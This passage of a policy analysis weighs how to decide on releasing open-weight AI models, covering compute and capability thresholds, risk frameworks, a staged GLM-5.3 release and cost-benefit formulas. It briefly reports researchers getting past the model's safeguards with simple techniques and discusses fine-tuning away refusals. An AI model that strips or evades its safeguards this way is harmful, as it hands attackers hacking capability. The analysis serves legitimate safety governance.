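A law that regulates developers by company size needs a threshold, and French firms have bunched just below thresholds of that kind. A developer might move a project into a separate business to stay under a limit on revenue or research spending. California's SB 53 partly prevents this by counting the revenue of affiliates, but it may not cover an independent partner that trains a model on a larger company's behalf.

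A rule based on company size is the least burdensome remedy for small developers, because most would have no duties under it. It can reduce gaming by the largest developers, but a regulator would still need a way to examine a dangerous open-weight model from a company below the size threshold.

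## Combining the indicators in one release decision

It makes sense to use the indicators in sequence, starting with those that are available early and easy to measure, such as training compute, to choose which models to study. Slower tests that take more resources, such as worst-case fine-tuning, can then inform the release decision.

Suppose developers plan 100 open-weight releases in a year. Running a $1 million fine-tuning test on every model would cost $100 million. If the developers instead use cheap indicators to choose 20 models to test for dangerous skills, then use those results to choose 5 for fine-tuning, the fine-tuning tests would cost $5 million.

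The weakness of a sequence is that a later stage can't correct an earlier mistake, because it never sees the models that the earlier stage cleared:

share of dangerous models caught = share flagged at stage 1 × share of those flagged at stage 2 × share of those flagged at stage 3

If three successive stages each flag 90 percent of the dangerous models that reach them, together they catch only 73 percent. The early stages should therefore have low thresholds, and any one of several triggers should be enough to send a model to the next stage. If training compute and a general capability index each missed 10 percent of dangerous models independently, only 1 percent would get past both. In practice their errors overlap, so the gain would be smaller.

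### Compute as a filter and capability as a trigger

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes different uses for three kinds of threshold. A compute threshold is only a first filter, as in Heim and Koessler's scheme. A capability threshold is the main trigger for extra safety measures, which can include pausing a release. A risk threshold sets a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. In principle it is the best basis for a decision, but estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable for it to be the only basis.

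Other industries use risk thresholds. The British nuclear industry treats a plant's risk to the public as unacceptable if a person's yearly chance of being killed by it is above 1 in 10,000, and as broadly acceptable if that chance is below 1 in a million. AI has far fewer past incidents to learn from. The relevant knowledge is also split, because companies know what their models can do and governments know more about potential attackers.

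Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then maps how a model could lead to harm and works out which capabilities would push the risk over that limit.

An invented example shows the steps. Suppose the limit for one kind of cyberattack is $100 million a year in added expected damage, 20 groups attempt the attack each year, and each success costs $500 million:

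added damage = groups × added chance of success × damage per success

$100 million = 20 × 1 percentage point × $500 million

The capability threshold is then the test score at which experts expect a model to raise a group's chance of success by 1 percentage point. If the company hosted the model and its monitoring stopped 16 of the 20 groups, the same limit would allow an increase of 5 points. The hardest part is estimating how the test score relates to the chance of success, a relationship the uplift trials have barely begun to measure.

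Koessler and colleagues think companies have paid too much attention to whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and too little to how likely that is, which can make thresholds too strict. They also warn that companies have an incentive to produce low risk estimates. One remedy is to have different assessors estimate different steps of an attack, so that no single assessor controls the overall estimate. Even then, they want risk estimates to inform decisions without determining them. Crossing a risk threshold might, for example, require a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests.

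### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

Koessler and colleagues wrote about advanced AI in general. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues published a framework specifically for open-weight models near the frontier. It has four dimensions:

- Deployment environment is where and how people use the model, and what oversight they are under.
- Threat source is who or what could cause the harm, from malicious users to accidents.
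- Enabling capability is what the model makes possible, including after a well-resourced actor has fine-tuned it.
- Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm.

A model crosses the risk threshold when the first three dimensions together exceed what society can absorb. Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgment instead of a separate pass mark for each dimension. The same model could therefore be acceptable in a society with good cyber defenses and unacceptable in one without them. This is a problem for open weights because publishing them makes the model available in both societies at once. A developer should probably give more weight to the less prepared society.

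The result puts the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Risk | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for maliciously fine-tuned versions | Full publication of the weights, with documentation and monitoring of the effects |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with safeguards | Restricted or staged, for example through vetted researchers or a hosted service |
| Red | Unacceptable because the model crosses a red line | Suspended or postponed until a new evaluation |

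If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, hosting sites, defenders and governments would have to limit the damage.

Tse and colleagues argue that capability thresholds should be lower for open-weight models than for closed ones because nobody monitors how people use the weights, more kinds of attackers can get them, and fine-tuning can make the model more capable than the released version. They don't say how much lower the thresholds should be, and a developer could easily count the effect of fine-tuning twice. Suppose a closed model's threshold is 60 points on a hacking test, fine-tuning adds 8 points, and the loss of monitoring justifies a margin of 5. The threshold for the released version would be 47. If the developer tests the fine-tuned version instead, the score already includes the 8 points, so the threshold should be 55.

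The framework also allows thresholds to rise. If defenders use open weights to find and fix weaknesses quickly enough, society can withstand the release of more capable models than before.

### How Z.AI released GLM-5.3

Z.AI's own model GLM-5.3 is the framework's main example of a staged release. According to Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, it uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, released two months earlier, and all its gains come from post-training. Its score on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, rose from 24.4 to 54.4. On another test, with six hours per task, it exploited 130 of 869 flaws, up from 39. Z.AI says the model's hacking skill developed faster than the company expected.

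Parameter count and pretraining compute could not have shown this change, because both models share the same base. Tse and colleagues recommend testing a model again after any material change to its data, later training, design, tools or form of release. This case supports that recommendation, since a developer that relied on the GLM-5.2 results would have underestimated the new model's score by more than half.

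Comparing GLM-5.3 with other models gives a less clear answer. On ExploitBench, it scored 22 points higher than the open-weight Kimi K3 and 24 points lower than the closed Fable 5. On CyberGym, which tests how well models find flaws, it scored 84.5 to Fable 5's 83.8. DeepSeek's later policy would put GLM-5.3 in the middle level based on ExploitBench and in the strictest level based on CyberGym.

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026 and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners tried the model first, followed by hosted access. Z.AI released the weights on August 28, according to KIberblick's German news report *GLM-5.3* (2026). In *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher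 at Concordia AI says this was the first time, to their knowledge, that a Chinese laboratory publicly gave safety as its reason for delaying open weights.

According to the same article, Z.AI added screening of risky requests, monitoring, and training the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training changes the weights. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.AI. The result matters mainly for judging the risk from people who couldn't remove the model's refusals themselves.

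The delay was too short for most outside testing. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, finished assessing GLM-5.2 on July 8, 22 days after its release. It published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17, 20 days after the weights came out, and found it the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity, as Fasano and colleagues report. In October, the security company Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). If CAISI had received the model on the day of the announcement and worked at the same speed, a delay of about three weeks might have let its assessment inform the release decision.

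Tse and colleagues don't say which zone GLM-5.3 was in. The staged release fits the yellow zone, but it ended in full publication, which they reserve for the green zone in their table. Readers would need the results of Z.AI's worst-case tests to judge whether two weeks of work moved the model from yellow to green.

### Four models that divide the indicators

Four hypothetical models show how the indicators can conflict. Three are from 2026: a small model distilled from a private teacher trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, a very large mixture of experts, and a model pretrained on data with hazardous biology filtered out. The fourth is a closed model from 2024 whose developer now wants to publish the weights.

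The compute figures use the 6ND estimate, with 20 trillion training tokens for the distilled and sparse models, 12 trillion for the filtered one and 15 trillion for the old one. Effective compute includes an assumed tenfold efficiency gain for each year after 2024. Memory is calculated at 4 bits per parameter, plus 20 percent. Each attempt at a hacking task costs 5 cents per billion active parameters, and the hacking score is the chance that an attempt succeeds. The best existing open-weight model scores 60 in biology and 57 in hacking.

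| Indicator | Distilled | Sparse | Filtered | Old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 9 billion | 1 trillion | 200 billion | 500 billion |
| Active parameters | 9 billion | 30 billion | 200 billion | 500 billion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 4.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Effective compute (FLOP) | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 × 10²⁷ | 4.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Biology score, without tools | 45 | 55 | 27 | 25 |
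| Hacking score | 30 | 62 | 56 | 8 |
| Gap to best open model, biology | −15 | −5 | −33 | −35 |
| Gap to best open model, hacking | −27 | +5 | −1 | −49 |
| Cost of removing refusals | Very low | Low, but needs a server | Low | Low, but needs a server |
| Memory needed | 5 GB | 600 GB | 120 GB | 300 GB |
| Cost per completed hacking task | $1.50 | $2.42 | $18 | $313 |
| Training data | Unfiltered | Unfiltered | Biology filtered | Unfiltered |

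A regulator that used only the European compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would examine the filtered and old models but skip the sparse one, which is the most capable of the four at hacking. The old model ranks last by effective compute, but it would rank second if efficiency had improved only threefold each year. The sparse model ranks first by parameter count only if the regulator counts total parameters.

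| Model | Signs of low hazard | Signs of high hazard | Test that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled | Size, compute, modest scores | Powerful teacher, runs on a laptop, cheapest per task | Both skills after fine-tuning and with tools, compared with the teacher and with other laptop models |
| Sparse | Training compute, active parameters | Total parameters, best hacking score | Worst-case fine-tuning for hacking, then attacks on simulated networks |
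| Filtered | Biology score, training data | Compute, hacking score | Biology questions with a search tool and relevant papers, then fine-tuning on the missing material; hacking tests as for any other model |
| Old | Both scores, cost per task | Parameter count, highest training compute | Further training with current methods, compared with the same training on a current open model |

The old model is probably the easiest to clear for release. Its low scores aren't enough on their own, because new training can greatly improve an existing base, as it did with GLM-5.3. But an attacker with the skill to retrain the old model would get more from a newer open model that is cheaper to run. If the retraining test confirms this, publishing the old weights adds little risk.

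The distilled model is well behind the best open-weight model, but few people can run the best model at home. A fairer comparison is with other models that fit on a laptop. If the distilled model is much better than those, releasing it could add risk even though it wouldn't raise the highest score among open models.

The filtered model's biology score measures only recall. If search and a few papers raise the score from 27 to 50, the filter has made misuse less convenient but not much harder. The filter also doesn't address hacking, where the model nearly matches the best open model.

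Only the sparse model might be more skilled than the best open model already available. Its 5-point lead could be measurement error, so the developer should give the current best open model the same fine-tuning and compare the two again. If the lead remains, it would justify at least a staged release.

Averaging the indicators into one score would hide these differences. The filtered model's low biology score doesn't reduce the damage the model could do by hacking, so the release decision should follow the worst verdict, as it does under DeepSeek's policy.

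### Comparing benefit with harm

Once the tests are complete, a developer can compare what a release would add on each side:

value of releasing now = B − p × H

Releasing a model's weights now is better than withholding them if p is less than B ÷ H. Here, p is the probability that the model is dangerous, and B is the benefit of publishing the weights compared with keeping the model behind a hosted service. H is the added harm if the model turns out to be dangerous, beyond what existing models already make possible.

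All the numbers in the following example are illustrative. Suppose B is 10 and H is 200. Releasing now then has a positive value if p is below 5 percent. But the developer could also wait for a test that catches 80 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless ones. The delay reduces the benefit from 10 to 9, and the developer publishes the weights only if the model passes:

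value of testing first = 9 × chance of passing − 200 × chance that the model is dangerous and passes

| Probability that the model is dangerous | Release now | Test first | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.0 | 7.6 | 0 |
| 4% | 2.0 | 6.2 | 0 |
| 20% | −30.0 | −1.2 | 0 |

When p is 4 percent, releasing now looks worthwhile by the simple rule, but testing first is worth three times as much. Testing is the best option when p is between about 1.2 and 17 percent. Below that range, the loss from delay outweighs the benefit of testing, and above it, even a model that passes is too risky to publish.

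Much of this difference arises because published weights can't be recalled. If the company could recall the model at the first sign of trouble and avoid 90 percent of the harm, H would fall to 20. At a probability of 4 percent, releasing now would then be worth 9.2 and testing first 7.7. A company can therefore reasonably launch a hosted model, which it can withdraw, on evidence too weak to justify publishing the model's weights.

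Staging can help even without a test, by giving defenders time to prepare. If the same delay reduced H from 200 to 150, the value of the release at 4 percent would rise from 2 to 3. Using the delay for both preparation and testing would raise it to 6.6. But waiting is worth less if defenders don't use the time, or if a competitor is about to publish an equally capable model.

Commey derives a related rule for the case in which a hostile state already has an equally capable model. Publishing with safeguards is then better than keeping control if:

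added benefit + harm that defenders prevent − added misuse > discount rate × permanent loss

The first three terms are yearly amounts. The permanent loss is a one-time loss from being unable to recall the weights, and multiplying it by the discount rate converts it to a yearly amount. In Commey's illustrative baseline, the added benefit is 0.26, the added misuse is 0.21, the discount rate is 0.35 and the permanent loss is 0.38. With these values, publishing is better if defenders with the weights prevent more than about 0.08 units of harm a year. Doubling the permanent loss raises this threshold to about 0.22.

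Commey compared all four release policies at the baseline. Early access for defenders followed by publication scored −1.07, slightly better than immediate publication with safeguards (−1.11). Permanent control scored −1.46. The best head start was 1.72 years, but Commey warns against treating that as a recommendation because it is close to the model's two-year maximum.

Nobody can measure p, B or H precisely, so a release decision shouldn't rest on a rule like this alone. The rule is more useful for finding out what a disagreement is about. Two people who agree on the test results may still disagree about the benefit of open weights or how much damage the worst case would do.

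### Who should carry the burden of proof

People also disagree about what to do when the evidence is inconclusive. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that governments should allow powerful open models by default and restrict them only when there is confident evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce.

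Good arguments support this position. Licensing and liability rules are harder on open developers, who can't control what others do with their weights. Keeping open models behind the frontier would leave researchers, businesses and governments dependent on a few companies. Parties other than the developer can also prevent harm. For example, DNA suppliers can screen orders, and security companies can fix vulnerabilities.

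The commentary's factual claim has held up less well. In August 2025 it said that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, which is now hard to maintain for hacking because GLM-5.3 can build working attacks on its own. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, observes that the release gave both sides of the debate some support. Z.AI delayed the weights because of the danger, then judged that it could publish them.

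Özcan and colleagues favor precaution and want developers to publish advanced models only when there is credible evidence that the risks can be effectively mitigated. In their view, the lack of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety, because the first clear sign that a model is dangerous might come after its release. They also point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

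The commentary accepts that governments could, if necessary, require outside evaluations before release and a documented decision, while Özcan and colleagues support openness once a developer has shown that a model is safe enough. The two positions differ mainly over how to treat a model that has passed tests too weak to show the most harm it could do.

The release decision depends heavily on how good the test is. In the illustrative example, a test that caught 80 percent of dangerous models justified publishing a model that passed as long as its initial probability of danger was below about 17 percent. If the test caught only 40 percent, the limit would fall to about 7 percent. A model with an initial probability of 10 percent should therefore be published if it passes the better test, but not if it passes only the weaker one.

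A precautionary rule can also be too strict. No fine-tuning test can establish the true worst case, so a rule that required proof of it would block every capable model. A precautionary regulator has to specify in advance which tests would be enough, and with what budget and margin, while supporters of release by default have to specify what would count as confident evidence before anyone has been harmed.

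The burden of proof could also depend on what the release would add. The old model in the example is far behind what people can already download and run, so anyone who wants to stop its release should have to show why. The sparse model might make a new level of hacking skill permanently available, so its developer should have to show that the danger is acceptable.
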